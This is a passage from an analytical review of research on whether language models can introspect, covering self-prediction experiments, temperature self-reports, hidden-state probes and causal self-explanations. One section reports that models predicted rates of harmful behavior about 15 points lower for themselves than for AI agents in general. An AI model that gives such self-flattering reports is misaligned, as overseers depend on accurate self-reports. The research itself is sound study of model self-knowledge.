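Whether this counts as introspection depends on the definition. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, accept that self-simulation involves privileged access but deny that it requires the model to represent its own states. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) similarly attributes the self-advantage to a model's access to its learned abstractions, without explicit awareness of how it processes them.

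### Later tests of self-prediction

In *Me, Myself, and π*, Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) looked for a self-advantage without training models to predict themselves. They asked ten models to predict one of the first ten words of their answer, or the decision they would reach after reasoning about a moral dilemma. In two other tasks, a model had to identify which wording of a question had led to a given answer, or guess a secret word from clues written by a copy of itself. On average, models did better on tasks about their own behavior than other models did, and a difference that large would occur by chance only about 2% of the time.

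However, these observers had no record of the subject's behavior, so they were much easier to beat than those in the 2024 study. The predictions may also have been easier to make. GPT-4o got 56% of the words right without any training, whereas in the earlier study it predicted only 9% of its third words correctly, even after training on 30,000 examples. The prompts or scoring must have differed a good deal, because both studies nominally used the same model.

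Naphade and colleagues also studied how GPT-5.2 predicts its own decisions in moral dilemmas. They asked it for an immediate decision, a prediction of what it would decide after reasoning, and a decision with written reasoning. The predictions were closer to the reasoned decisions than the immediate decisions were. This would be impressive if the model had foreseen the result of its reasoning without doing the reasoning, since the models in the 2024 study had failed on long outputs.

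The researchers looked for a mechanism in Qwen3-32B, a smaller model whose hidden states they could examine. Asking this model for a prediction changed its attention, the part of each layer that determines how much weight to give each earlier word. At layer 60, attention was spread more evenly over the dilemma than when the model decided immediately. Transferring this pattern to the immediate decision produced about 24% of the difference between the two responses.

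They suggest that spreading attention leads to a broader analysis of the dilemma, as written reasoning would. If so, the model may be thinking a little harder about the dilemma rather than predicting its own decision. Another model might improve in the same way, so this mechanism doesn't clearly involve privileged access. It also differs from the two steps in the Mount Fuji example, which the experiment didn't test.

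In another experiment, Naphade and colleagues trained the smaller Qwen3-8B to begin its answers to 500 questions with randomly chosen words. They then asked what its first or second word would be, and it often named the word it had learned, although they had not trained it to predict its answers. As with GPT-4o's changed behavior, training on ordinary answers carried over to questions about those answers. But they allowed the model to respond only with one of the 50 words used in training. It may have learned to produce a certain word whenever it saw a certain question, regardless of what else they asked.

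Later studies that trained both subject and observer have often failed to find an advantage for the subject on harder questions. *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (2026) found no consistent advantage when Llama and Qwen models explained their own and each other's behavior, and *Generalized Correctness Models* (2025) found none when models predicted which answers would be correct. These findings don't contradict the 2024 result, because a model can simulate its answer without learning what caused it or whether it is true.

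Simulating one answer also does little to help a model predict its general tendencies. Similarly, a person can't tell how often she interrupts people by imagining one conversation. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) examined how models describe their own behavior across different situations and found that the descriptions were generic. They did not tend to be better in more capable models.

A model can avoid internal simulation if it can consult a copy of itself. *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models usually can't work out what they would have decided in different circumstances, so it lets the model put the altered question to a fresh copy and see what the copy decides. This gives the model accurate information about its own behavior, but an observer who can run the same copy can get the same information.

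## Untrained models reporting on themselves, with a control for similarity

Llama and GPT-4o learned from different text and often answer the same prompt differently. In Binder and colleagues' study, Llama may have predicted its own answers better than GPT-4o predicted them only because of these differences. A second Llama, trained separately on the same text, might have predicted the first Llama's answers just as well. A model is more similar to itself than to any other model, so each model would predict itself best even if only similarity mattered.

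Siyuan Song, Jennifer Hu and Kyle Mahowald designed an experiment to address this objection in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*. They used models that had not been trained to predict themselves, and compared them with near-copies and unrelated models.

### How similarity alone produces a self-advantage

Suppose we show model A 100 pairs of sentences and ask which sentence in each pair is better English. A also assigns one sentence in each pair a higher probability, and we call that sentence its preference. Suppose also that A answers from grammar rules it learned in training, without using its own probabilities. Its answers still match its preferences on 70 pairs, because both come from the same training text. We then also compare A's answers with other models' preferences.

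| Model | Pairs on which it shares A's preference | Pairs on which its preference matches A's answer |
|---|---|---|
| A itself | 100 | 70 |
| Near-copy of A | 96 | 70 |
| Relative of A | 86 | 66 |
| Unrelated model | 70 | 60 |

A's answers describe the near-copy just as well as they describe A, so the 10-point self-advantage we find when comparing A with the unrelated model does not show that A can look up its own preferences. We might have concluded that it can if we had tested only the unrelated model.

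Here we ask which model A's answers describe best, rather than the usual question of which model describes A best. Song, Hu and Mahowald paired every model with every other in both roles, so their data cover both questions.

### Two measures of one preference

To find the probability a model gives to a sentence, we multiply together the probabilities of its words, each computed from the words before it. The first of the researchers' two measures is the difference between the logarithms of two sentences' probabilities:

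ΔDirect = log P(S₁) − log P(S₂)

Suppose that after "The keys to the cabinet," a model gives "are" a probability of .30 and "is" a probability of .06, and the rest of the sentence is equally likely either way. The sentence with "are" is then five times as probable, and the difference between the two log probabilities is log 5, or about 1.6. The difference is positive when the model gives the first sentence a higher probability, and it grows with the ratio of the two probabilities. These probabilities determine what the model writes, so the researchers can check its answers against them.

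The second measure comes from asking the model a question, such as which of two numbered sentences is better English. The researchers compared the log probabilities of the answers "1" and "2," then swapped the sentences and averaged the two results to cancel out any bias toward answering "1." In the grammar experiment, they used eight wordings of the question. For every pair of models A and B, including each model paired with itself, they correlated A's answers with B's preferences.

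The 21 models came from the Llama, Qwen, OLMo and Mistral families. They ranged from 1.5 billion to 405 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets. Song, Hu and Mahowald ranked pairs of models in five steps of similarity:

1. the same model
2. copies trained from different random seeds, which for OLMo meant seeing the same text in a different order
3. versions of one model with and without training to follow instructions
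4. other models from one family
5. unrelated models

They also measured similarity as the correlation between two models' preferences, which requires no questions at all. Finally, they fitted a regression of this form:

match(A, B) = a + b × similarity(A, B) + an adjustment for the type of pair

Here the match is the correlation between A's answers and B's preferences, and the adjustment is 0 when A and B are the same model. If models have special access to their own preferences, the other types of pair should match less well than their similarity predicts, so their adjustments should be negative.

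### Grammar and word prediction

The grammar experiment used 1,048 pairs of sentences, one grammatical and one not. Every model scored above chance in both its answers and its preferences, so the models at least roughly understood the questions. The main analysis kept only the 294 pairs on which at least 5% of the models disagreed, since a pair that every model gets right can't test a model's self-knowledge. On these pairs, no correlation between answers and preferences exceeded .25, even when both came from the same model.

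Models' answers matched their own preferences only .03 better than they matched the preferences of unrelated models. No other type of pair differed significantly from a model paired with itself. After similarity was controlled for, the adjustments for relatives and unrelated models were both +.05, the opposite of what we would expect if models had special access to their own preferences. The adjustment for near-copies was .004 and not significant.

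Grammar might be hard to introspect about, so the second experiment tested something simpler, the next word. One item offered "base" and "untrained" as continuations of "Some cosmetics additionally use olive oil as their." The researchers used four sets of 1,000 items, drawn from Wikipedia, recent news, nonsense sentences and random words. Items in the last two sets have no right answer, so models are less likely to agree with each other and a model's self-knowledge should be easier to detect. The result was the same in all four sets.

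The OLMo family allowed the closest comparison because it included models that differed only in their random seed. These are the average correlations within that family between a model's answers and preferences.

| Material | Same model | Other OLMo models |
|---|---|---|
| Grammar, 294 disputed pairs | .134 | .145 |
| Grammar, all pairs | .363 | .362 |
| Wikipedia | .361 | .354 |
| News | .398 | .395 |
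| Nonsense sentences | .161 | .155 |
| Random words | .188 | .180 |

The same model does better in five of the six rows, but always by less than .01, and none of the differences is significant. The rows all come from the same few models, so it means little that most of the differences are in the same direction.

### What a near-copy can hide

A near-copy is a good control when the subject outperforms it. But the closer the copy, the smaller the advantage the subject can show. Suppose a woman measures her height with an unreliable tape and has a twin of almost exactly the same height. Her readings will fit her twin nearly as well as they fit her, even though she took them from her own body.

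In the invented example, A and its near-copy disagree on only four pairs. If A read its preferences perfectly, its answers would match its own preferences on 100 pairs and the copy's on 96. If it read them correctly only 70% of the time, its expected lead would be less than 2 pairs. The same arithmetic applies to correlations. If two OLMo copies' preferences correlate .95, and a model's answers reflect only an error-prone reading of its own preferences, then a correlation of .36 with its own preferences implies one of .95 × .36, or about .34, with its copy's, so the experiment would have to detect a difference of about .02.

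The regression can miss self-knowledge in a similar way. If a model reads its own preferences with random errors, its answers match another model's preferences in proportion to how similar the two models are. A model paired with itself then lies on the same straight line as every other pair, and the regression finds no extra effect for it. In the grammar experiment, however, unrelated models matched better than this proportional rule predicts, so the models' answers about grammar seem to draw at least partly on knowledge that different models share.

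*Prompts and probabilities in the linguistic assessment of language models* (2026) suggests that knowledge may consist of facts about grammar, which a model knows in the way that a person knows a bread recipe, separately from the implicit knowledge it uses to write. It also cautions that the conclusion about introspection rests on null results. A difference that isn't significant may still be real but too small for the experiment to detect. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) recommends reporting an equivalence bound, which states how large an undetected effect could be. Song, Hu and Mahowald give significance levels but no such bound.

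Also, only three of their eight grammar questions were about which sentence the model would produce. The other five were about English, and a model could answer those well by reciting a rule, without reporting anything about itself. The researchers chose the task because linguists treat people's judgments of grammar as introspective, but a person can also answer from what she learned at school.

The choice of models also limits the conclusion. The researchers needed probabilities that are unavailable for most commercial models, so they tested only models that anyone can download. Their seed copies had 7 or 13 billion parameters, and they had none for the largest models. The results show that the comparison with unlike models was too weak a test, but they don't show that Binder and colleagues' trained models lacked an advantage, because nobody had trained the models tested here to report on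 themselves.

### Can a model tell its own temperature?

Another dispute concerns sampling temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model chooses words. Suppose a model gives one word a probability of .8 and another .2. At temperature 1, it picks them at those rates. At temperature 2, the probabilities become about .67 and .33, and at temperature .5, about .94 and .06. This adjustment happens after the model has computed its probabilities, so the model can detect the setting only through its effect on the words already written.

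Comșa and Shanahan (2025), in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, propose a "lightweight" definition of introspection. A self-report counts as introspective if it accurately describes an internal state that helped to cause the report. Their first example fails this test. Google's Gemini wrote a poem about elephants and, when asked about its creative process, claimed to have read the poem aloud several times. Gemini couldn't have done so, and they thought it was imitating human writers.

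Comșa and Shanahan accepted a second case. Gemini usually denied having a temperature when asked directly, so they had it write a short sentence about elephants and then judge from that sentence whether its temperature was high or low. At a low temperature, it wrote that elephants are the largest land animals on Earth and answered "low." At a high one, it wrote "Relentless hordes stampeded across flood plains for love hidden in quivering scents" and answered "high." The temperature affected the answer through the sentence. They offered this as an illustration, not a measurement of accuracy, and noted that the model was sometimes wrong.

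This kind of self-knowledge fits Bem's account. The model draws a conclusion from what it has just done, like the woman who infers from her long drives that she likes Thai food. Anyone else who read the sentence about relentless hordes could draw the same conclusion. The lightweight definition allows for this. It follows philosophical accounts in which people learn about their own minds by much the same methods they use on others, although Comșa and Shanahan take no position on whether those accounts are right about people.

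Song, Lederman, Hu and Mahowald replied in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025). They imagine an experimenter who takes a sleeping man's temperature and shows him the thermometer when he wakes. If he then correctly reports a fever, he meets the lightweight definition, but few people would say that he has introspected, because anyone in the room could have read the same thermometer.

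They propose instead that introspection is a process that gives a system information about its own internal states more reliably than any process that a third party with no special knowledge of the situation could use with the same amount of computation or less. The limit on computation matters because an outsider with enough computing power can learn almost anything about a model, for example by copying its hidden states and training a probe on them. A model would introspect if it could report, with little computation, something that an outsider could find only with a probe that requires much more. Its reports could sometimes be wrong, as long as they were more reliable than those of an outsider using no more computation.

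To see what the temperature reports depended on, the researchers asked GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and two newer Gemini models to write factual sentences, crazy sentences or sentences of no specified kind about elephants, unicorns or murlocs (video game creatures). They varied the temperature from 0 to 2 in steps of 0.1. Whatever the real setting, every model nearly always reported a high temperature after writing a crazy sentence on request and a low one after writing a factual sentence. Three of the four also reported a high temperature more often for the imaginary creatures than for elephants.

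In a second study, the models judged the temperature of sentences that they or other models had written at clearly low or high temperatures. Models judged their own sentences no more accurately than other models did, but no group did better than chance.

The first study is more informative because it shows that the reports followed the style of the sentence even when the request, not the temperature, had determined that style. The tie in the second study is weaker evidence about privileged access, because subject and observer both failed the task. The comparison also put the subject at a slight disadvantage. It reported its temperature while still running at that temperature, so its judgment was more random at high settings, while the observers judged at temperature 0. But a fairer comparison might also have ended in a tie, since the only trace of the temperature was in text that the observers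 could also read.

Taken literally, Song, Lederman and colleagues' definition excludes even successful self-prediction, although they cite Binder and colleagues' result as evidence of privileged self-access. They let the third party prompt the model, which is why a model that infers its temperature from its own text doesn't qualify. But an outsider who wants to know the second letter of GPT-4o's answer can also prompt GPT-4o and read the letter off. This takes about as much computation as asking for a prediction and is more reliable. To avoid excluding self-prediction, they would have to specify how an observer may use the subject.

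### Untrained self-prediction in 2026

Naphade and colleagues found an advantage for untrained models, but they had no control for similarity. Three of their ten models came from OpenAI and three from Google, so they could have checked whether close relatives predicted each other nearly as well as they predicted themselves, but they averaged over the other models instead. They also chose tasks on which the models gave varied answers, so that no model could succeed by giving a standard response. This made each observer's answers a poorer guide to the subject's, which increases the advantage that similarity alone would produce.

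The size of the advantage is also hard to establish. Naphade and colleagues say in their text that they compared each model's score with the mean of all the others, but the caption to their main chart refers to the average of the best-scoring models, which is a much tougher standard. Their results table has a "self introspection" row, which we can compare with the average of the rows for the ten models.

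| Task | "Self introspection" | Average of the ten models' rows |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting a word of the answer | 54.6% | 52.3% |
| Predicting a decision after reasoning | 68.7% | 62.5% |
| Identifying the wording of a question | 39.1% | 43.4% |
| Guessing a word from clues | 94.4% | 95.3% |

The paper doesn't explain how these rows relate. If the first column shows how well models predicted themselves and the second how well they predicted models in general, the advantage appears in only two of the four tasks.

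*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) reports that models' explanations of their own behavior help predict it better than other models' explanations do. But all the other explainers came from different families, so this comparison also lacks a near-copy of the model being explained.

*Strangers to Themselves* used a test much closer to the one for grammar. Its models predicted their own behavior in nine evaluations, including how often they would abandon a correct answer when a user pushed back. Even after the models saw the exact test questions, their predictions correlated almost as well with other models' behavior (.25) as with their own (.27). Asking the models about "capable AI agents in general" instead of about themselves worked at least as well.

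Similarity between the models doesn't fully explain why the advantage was so small. The models did behave nearly alike in the evaluation of general knowledge, where only about 4% of the reliably measurable variation was specific to one model. But in evaluations of whether models followed a company's policies while using tools, that figure reached about 97%, and there was still no consistent self-advantage.

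When a model was given a record of its own behavior in other parts of an evaluation, its predictions for the rest correlated .19 with what it did. Claude Sonnet 4, an outside observer given the same record, predicted the model's behavior better, with a correlation of .28. It was probably a more capable analyst than some of the subjects, but they evidently had no private information useful enough to make up for that.

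The study also tested more capable models than the earlier work on grammar did, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5. On four evaluations that allowed a comparison, the correlation between self-reports and behavior was only .02 higher for these models than for smaller ones. The uncertainty interval is −.12 to .17, so a moderate improvement remains possible.

Asking models about themselves did change their answers in one respect. When a high rate meant harmful behavior, they predicted rates about 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general. The students who expected to buy more charity daffodils than their peers showed a similar bias. Both the students and the models gave more flattering answers about themselves without drawing on better information.

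Models also struggle to predict where their own reasoning will vary. Reber, Reber and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?*, had models forecast each of 59 college basketball games nine times. They then looked for cruxes, which are questions on which a model's forecasts disagreed and whose answers could have changed its conclusion. Beforehand, a model that had read the same scouting reports listed the cruxes it expected. After the researchers grouped similar questions, only 13% of the groups contained both expected and actual cruxes, while shuffling the labels at random would have produced 39%. Models also predicted each other's cruxes, and were at most marginally better at predicting their own. This comparison didn't control for similarity, but there was very little advantage for similarity to explain.

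## Predicting a model's correct answers from its own or another model's hidden states

A model that reports inaccurately on itself may still contain the information needed for an accurate report. Researchers can look for this information by applying probes to the model's hidden states, without asking the model about itself.

Researchers give the same questions to a subject model and another model, then train a separate probe on each model's hidden states to predict whether the subject will answer correctly. If the probe on the subject is more accurate, the subject's hidden states contain information about its success that the other model's lack. The subject itself makes no prediction, so the result doesn't show that it could use or report this information.

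The observer has the question and a record of which earlier questions the subject got right, but no access to the subject's hidden states. Another model's hidden states serve as a detailed analysis of the question.

### An early mixed result

In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) trained models to estimate, before answering a question, the probability that they would get it right. For example, when asked which state's rodeo hall of fame dates from 2013, their largest model estimated an 18% chance that it would answer correctly. The estimate rose to 78% when the researchers put a Wikipedia article about the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame before the question.

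A model could predict its own success well just by learning which questions are generally hard. To test this, the researchers compared two 12-billion-parameter models with the same design but different training text. Model A was trained on four passes through a high-quality collection, and model B on one pass plus a larger amount of lower-quality web text. After training each model to predict its own success at trivia, the researchers looked at the 650 test questions that only model A got right and the 826 that only model B got right.

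| | Questions only A got right | Questions only B got right |
|---|---|---|
| A's average estimate for itself | 46% | 41% |
| B's average estimate for itself | 41% | 48% |

Each model was slightly more confident about the questions that it could answer and the other could not. If the estimates had reflected only general difficulty, both models would have been more confident about the same questions.

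The researchers then trained each model to predict the other's success as well as its own. They measured accuracy by AUC, which is how often a success gets a higher score than a failure. Guessing gives an AUC of .5. The studies of people predicting their own recognition used a similar measure, the share of pairs in the right order.

| Model making the predictions | AUC for A's success | AUC for B's success |
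|---|---|---|
| A | .863 | .846 |
| B | .863 | .872 |

B was better than A at predicting B's correct answers, but A was no better than B at predicting A's. Kadavath and colleagues found much the same when they looked only at the questions on which the models differed. They retrained the models instead of applying probes to unchanged hidden states, so the scores partly reflect how well each model learned the task.

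### Better predictors and easier questions

*Generalized Correctness Models* repeated the comparison with larger models on MMLU, a collection of exam questions. When the models saw only the question, Llama3-70B predicted its own success with 77.6% accuracy and Qwen2.5-72B predicted Llama's with 78.2%. But Llama answers about 78% of these questions correctly, so always predicting success would be about as accurate. AUC is more informative than accuracy because it measures only how well a predictor distinguishes successes from failures.

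| Model making the predictions | AUC for Llama's success | AUC for Qwen's success |
|---|---|---|
| Llama | .747 | .732 |
| Qwen | .753 | .763 |

Qwen predicted both models better than Llama did, but its lead was .031 when it predicted itself and only .006 when it predicted Llama. If we attribute the part of the lead common to both tasks to general skill, a self-advantage of about .013 remains. The same calculation gives about .013 for the two models from 2022, and .009 and .005 for two pairs of smaller models in the 2025 study. All four advantages are positive, but each on its own is small enough that it could be due to chance.

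Subject knowledge was more useful. When the predictors could also see Llama's answers, Qwen judged them with 84.4% accuracy and Llama with 80.7%. A predictor that sees an answer can check it, and Qwen could answer more of the questions correctly. In another test, five small models judged one another's success without training for the task. Qwen3-8B was the best predictor of all five, while Gemma3-4B predicted each of the other four better than it predicted itself.

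The researchers also trained Qwen3-8B on the records of eight models, including its own. It then judged its own answers with 83.4% accuracy, compared with 81.4% for a version trained only on its own record. The first version was trained on eight times as many examples, but seven eighths of them were about other models, so much of what predicts one model's mistakes evidently also predicts another's.

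*Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts* (Seo, Lee and Yeo, 2025) traces part of this shared predictability to the questions themselves. Suppose a model gets 30% of history questions and 80% of science questions right, and a test contains equal numbers of both. A predictor that always expects failure in history and success in science will be right 75% of the time without access to the model's memory. If a probe is right 82% of the time, only the extra 7 points could come from anything more specific than the subject of the question.

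The format of a question can help a probe in the same way, because a model that knows nothing will still get about half of two-option questions right. Faulty marking can help too. For example, one dataset accepts only "physics" as Daniel Bernoulli's field, although he worked in several, so a probe can learn that models tend to be marked wrong on questions of this kind.

Seo and colleagues propose estimating how well a probe could do from such features and subtracting this from its score. They conclude that existing methods of predicting false answers rely heavily on the question, but question features may still do worse than hidden states. Subtraction also works neatly only if information about the question and information about the model don't overlap. For example, a model's hidden states might represent that it is bad at history. This would be information about itself, but anyone with a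 record of its answers could find it out.

### Probes on three models

These studies left open whether hidden states contain any private information about a model's success. Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, argue that the usual test could miss such information. They used three models of similar size, Qwen-2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B. Three datasets tested factual knowledge (Mintaka, TriviaQA and HotpotQA) and two tested mathematics (MATH and GSM1K).

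They recorded each model's hidden states at the last word of the question, before the model began its answer, and trained probes at every fifth layer. For each subject, they compared the probe on its own hidden states with the best probe on another model's. One of the other models was an embedding model, which converts text into lists of numbers but doesn't answer questions.

On the full test sets, probes on Llama and Qwen predicted their own model's success no better than probes on other models did. Gemma had a small advantage on factual questions, but its hidden states were usually also the best outside source for predicting the other two models' success. This suggests that Gemma's hidden states were generally more informative, as with the larger Qwen model on exam questions. No model had an advantage in mathematics.

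However, any two of the models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of the factual questions and 75% of the mathematics questions. A probe that predicts Gemma's correct answers will therefore usually be right about Llama too.

### How agreement can hide a private signal

Suppose a subject and another model each answer 100 questions. Both are right on 50, both are wrong on 30, only the subject is right on 10, and only the other model is right on 10. Suppose also that a probe can always tell from the other model's hidden states whether that model is right. If the probe predicts the same result for the subject, it will be correct on the 80 questions where both models are right or both are wrong, and incorrect on the other 20.

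The table compares this probe with two possible probes on the subject. One detects a private signal that is right 80% of the time on every kind of question. The other detects no private signal and uses how hard the question looks, which helps when the models agree but not when they disagree.

| Source of the prediction | Correct on the 80 agreements | Correct on the 20 disagreements | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
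| Other model's hidden states | 80 | 0 | 80 |
| Subject's hidden states, private signal | 64 | 16 | 80 |
| Subject's hidden states, no private signal | 60 | 10 | 70 |

The probe on the subject's hidden states has a private signal and correctly predicts the subject's result in 16 of the 20 cases where the two models' results differ. Across all 100 questions, however, it ties with the probe on the other model, so the overall scores alone could lead us to conclude that the subject's hidden states contain nothing special.

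Ashuach and colleagues trained their probes on all kinds of questions but scored them separately on the disagreements, where exactly one of the two models was right. If they had trained only on disagreements, a probe on the other model could have learned to detect that model's failures and predict success for the subject.

### Facts and mathematics

On the disagreements, probes on the subject did better for all three models on all three factual datasets, and all nine differences were statistically significant. The researchers describe the advantage as about 5%, which is the share of the observer's remaining shortfall that the subject's probe makes up:

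share = (subject's AUC − observer's AUC) / (1 − observer's AUC)

For example, if the observer's probe has an AUC of .500 and the subject's has .525, the subject's advantage in AUC is only .025, which is 5% of the .500 by which the observer's probe falls short of a perfect AUC. When the researchers added a larger model, Qwen-3-32B, as another observer, the original three models' nine advantages ranged from .015 to .034, and two were no longer significant.

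The advantage was close to zero in the early layers. It appeared roughly a quarter to two fifths of the way through each model and grew in later layers. This fits the idea that the private information comes from retrieving facts, since two models trained on different texts may store different information about the same person.

In mathematics, the subject had no advantage at any depth. Ashuach and colleagues suggest that the structure of a problem determines its difficulty, so any model can detect that difficulty. The timing of the measurement may also matter. The models answered factual questions in a few words, but could write up to about 1,500 words of working on a mathematics problem. A model may have no information about whether it will succeed before it starts, and gain some only when it gets stuck. GSM1K produced only 142 to 216 disagreements for each pair of models, so its results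 are less reliable than those from MATH, which had more than 2,500 for each pair.

Much of what the probes detected didn't depend on the full question. The researchers reduced each question to its names and nouns and gave the model a sentence saying that a text discussed them. For the factual datasets, probes on the resulting hidden states kept between 54% and 75% of their advantage over guessing. The model's familiarity with a name seems to be a large part of the signal. Most models will share some of this familiarity because their training data covers famous people, but the rest depends on what this model happened to learn.

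### Questions chosen by the observer's mistakes

Restricting the test to disagreements solves one problem but biases the comparison against the probe on the other model. The two models have opposite results on these questions, so a probe that detects the other model's own success will mispredict the subject's. In the example, the probe on the other model gets all 20 disagreements wrong. A probe on the subject that has no private signal gets 10 right by guessing, so it wins by 10 questions.

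Ashuach and colleagues consider a related explanation, that the questions on which models disagree are unusually hard and hidden states behave differently on them. They reply that this should reduce the accuracy of both kinds of probe equally, but the probes on other models lost more. However, selecting these questions would also make those probes lose more, so the reply doesn't answer this objection.

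A better test for private information is whether the subject's own probe beats chance on the disagreements. We can roughly estimate the AUCs from the differences and percentages reported for the test with the added observer. On the full factual datasets, most of the probes had AUCs of about .75. On the disagreements, the best probes on other models averaged between .48 and .56 across layers, and those on the subject between .50 and .57. Even at the best layer, the subject's probes reached only about .53 to .59, so they were barely able to predict which disagreements the subject would get right.

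Still, the selection alone can't produce the whole pattern. It hurts the probe on another model only if that model's hidden states contain information about its own success that doesn't apply equally to the subject. An advantage for the subject therefore suggests that at least one of the two models, though not necessarily the subject, contains private information. The results from 2022 help because they don't depend on an observer's score. Each model gave itself higher estimates on the questions that only it got right, which suggests that it had some information about its own success.

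Researchers could avoid most of this problem by choosing questions on which the subject disagrees with a third model, and comparing probes on the subject with probes on a different observer. They could also give one probe both models' hidden states and test whether it predicts better across the full test set than a probe given only the observer's.

### Classifiers that see only the input

Another model's hidden states contain a sophisticated analysis of the question. An observer, such as a simple classifier, can have much less information, with only the set of words in the question as input.

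Singh and colleagues used such classifiers to re-examine two studies in which models predicted labels that researchers had derived from the models' own hidden states. Because the models made predictions, these studies tested more than what their hidden states contained. In one, from 2025, Li Ji-An and colleagues had models read short descriptions of actions, such as telling a crying baby that you love her or that you hate her. They calculated a score for each description from the model's hidden states and used the scores to label the descriptions 0 or 1. They then showed the model some labeled descriptions and asked it to label new ones. Its accuracy was well above chance, and they took this as evidence that it could monitor its hidden states.

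Some of the scores came from a probe trained to tell right actions from wrong ones. A model could predict these labels by judging the actions, without monitoring its hidden states. To rule this out, Singh and colleagues scrambled the moral labels before training the probe. The new probe still scored every description from the model's hidden states, but the scores no longer depended on whether the action was right or wrong. The models' accuracy fell almost to what they would have got by always giving the more common label.

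Ji-An and colleagues had calculated other scores without moral labels, by finding the direction along which the hidden states varied most. To predict these scores, Singh and colleagues trained a classifier on the numbers that represent each word before the first layer processes it. They averaged these numbers over each description, which discards the order of the words. Given as many examples as the models, the classifier matched or exceeded their accuracy.

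The scrambled labels may have been too hard to learn. A hidden state contains thousands of numbers, and a few hundred examples can't determine how an arbitrary probe combines them. After a reviewer raised this problem, the researchers repeated the test with enough examples, using a Qwen model that can read much longer inputs, but its accuracy was still low. This failure shows that the original successes probably depended on the meaning of the text. It doesn't show that models lack access to more meaningful states, since a person can tell that she is hungry without being able to report the activity of an arbitrary group of her brain cells.

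In the other study, published in 2026, Noam Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues examined conflicts between what a model had learned and what a prompt told it. A prompt might say that according to Encyclopedia Britannica, Fiat made the Infiniti QX, and then ask who made it. The researchers measured how strongly the model's hidden states represented the true answer (Nissan) and the false one (Fiat), and sorted each measurement into one of three levels. After 30 examples, the model had to predict the levels for new prompts.

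Singh and colleagues gave their classifier only two names, such as "Infiniti QX" and "Fiat," with no sign that the prompt contained an error. These are the accuracies on tests with equal numbers of examples at each level, where guessing would score 33%.

| Level to predict | The model itself | Classifier that saw two names |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, true answer | 47% | 49% |
| Llama, false answer | 39% | 51% |
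| Gemma, true answer | 45% | 53% |
| Gemma, false answer | 41% | 50% |

The researchers suspect that the names indicate how often each appears in ordinary text, which affects both what a model remembers and how easily a prompt can mislead it. The classifier learned from 450 examples, though, and the models from 30. The comparison shows that the names contain enough information to predict the levels this well, but not that an observer could have learned to do so from 30 examples. A model with some private access might still have learned faster.

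### Changing a hidden state without changing the text

Ji-An and colleagues also reported that models could control their hidden states. They borrowed the idea from neurofeedback, in which people see a measure of their own brain activity and learn to change it. A model saw sentences labeled by a probe for moral content, then had to write one that fit a given label. The probe's output moved toward that label. But as Aoki and colleagues point out, a model asked to imitate examples about helping others can just write another sentence about helping others, and its hidden states will change along with the text.

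In another version, the researchers replaced the model's sentence with a fixed one, and the probe's output still changed. Aoki and colleagues think this version has a similar weakness, because the hidden states could reflect the kind of sentence the model was preparing to write.

Success at factual questions mostly fails to meet their strict definition of privileged access, because probes on other models can predict it fairly well from the question. Their own test follows that definition. A model had to repeat one sentence for 50 turns and received a score from 0 to 100 after each. The score came from a probe for tone, moral acceptability or truth, but the model wasn't told this. In some sessions a positive tone earned a high score, in others a negative tone did, and in a third group the scores were random. An outsider who read the conversation would see the same sentence repeated with a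 list of numbers.

The researchers tested four models, three kinds of probe and five layers. For each combination they measured the probe's output and what the model said about the sentence, such as whether it was positive or negative. After 50 turns, 45 of the 120 comparisons showed a statistically significant difference in the direction that control would produce. But the effects were all small and varied greatly between models and topics. Tone accounted for 24 of the 45 and truth for 8. Telling the models that the scores came from their hidden states didn't help, as there were then 38 significant differences instead of 45.

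After correction for the number of tests, 45 results are too many to dismiss as luck, but the scores could have caused some of them. High scores may make a conversation's tone more positive. When a positive tone earned high scores, they would have made the tone even more positive, and when it earned low scores, they would have made it less positive. The two kinds of session would then have become increasingly different without any control by the model, especially in tone, where the researchers found the most effects. They could check this by replaying the scores from one sentence's session while the model repeats a different sentence.

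The models' failure to show reliable control doesn't rule out private information in their hidden states. A model could pass Aoki and colleagues' test only by using such information, but it might have the information and be unable to change it. The task is also harder than reporting a state, because the model has to discover from the scores alone which state to change.

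## What caused a model's answer: its own account against other models'

Nisbett and Bellows had to compare groups of women, because a woman who had read the job applicant's file with the spilled coffee could not then read the version without it as if for the first time. With a language model, researchers can present each version in a separate conversation, so nothing carries over from one to the other. Apart from random variation, any difference between the two answers is the effect of the coffee on this particular model. The researchers can then ask both the model and an observer whether the coffee mattered.

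Studies from 2025 and 2026 that used this or a similar method found self-advantages from zero to about 25 percentage points. The largest probably arise more because models can predict their own answers, as in Binder and colleagues' experiments, than because they know what influenced them.

### Preferences that nobody could guess

A model can say how much ceiling height matters in choosing an apartment by relying on what most people like. In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) prevented this by giving models random preferences. They made up 100 kinds of choice, each for a different character, such as Macbeth buying a condo or Thor buying a refrigerator. The options in each kind differed on five attributes, and they gave every attribute a random weight between −100 and 100, so Macbeth was as likely to prefer low ceilings as high ones.

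They fine-tuned GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o mini on 50 choices for each character. Each example included an instruction to imagine being the character, a description of two options, and the option that scored higher under the character's weights, but not the weights themselves. The models then made 50 new choices for each character, and the researchers estimated weights from these choices, much as other researchers had done for people choosing homes. The estimates correlated .84 with the random weights for GPT-4o and .87 for GPT-4o mini, so the models had largely adopted the preferences.

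In separate conversations, the models imagined facing a choice as Macbeth and reported how heavily they weighed each attribute, without choosing. They couldn't see their earlier choices, so they couldn't infer the weights from those choices in the way Bem's theory would suggest. The table shows how closely their reports correlated with the weights estimated from their choices.

| Model making the report | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini |
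|---|---|---|
| Before any training | .10 | −.01 |
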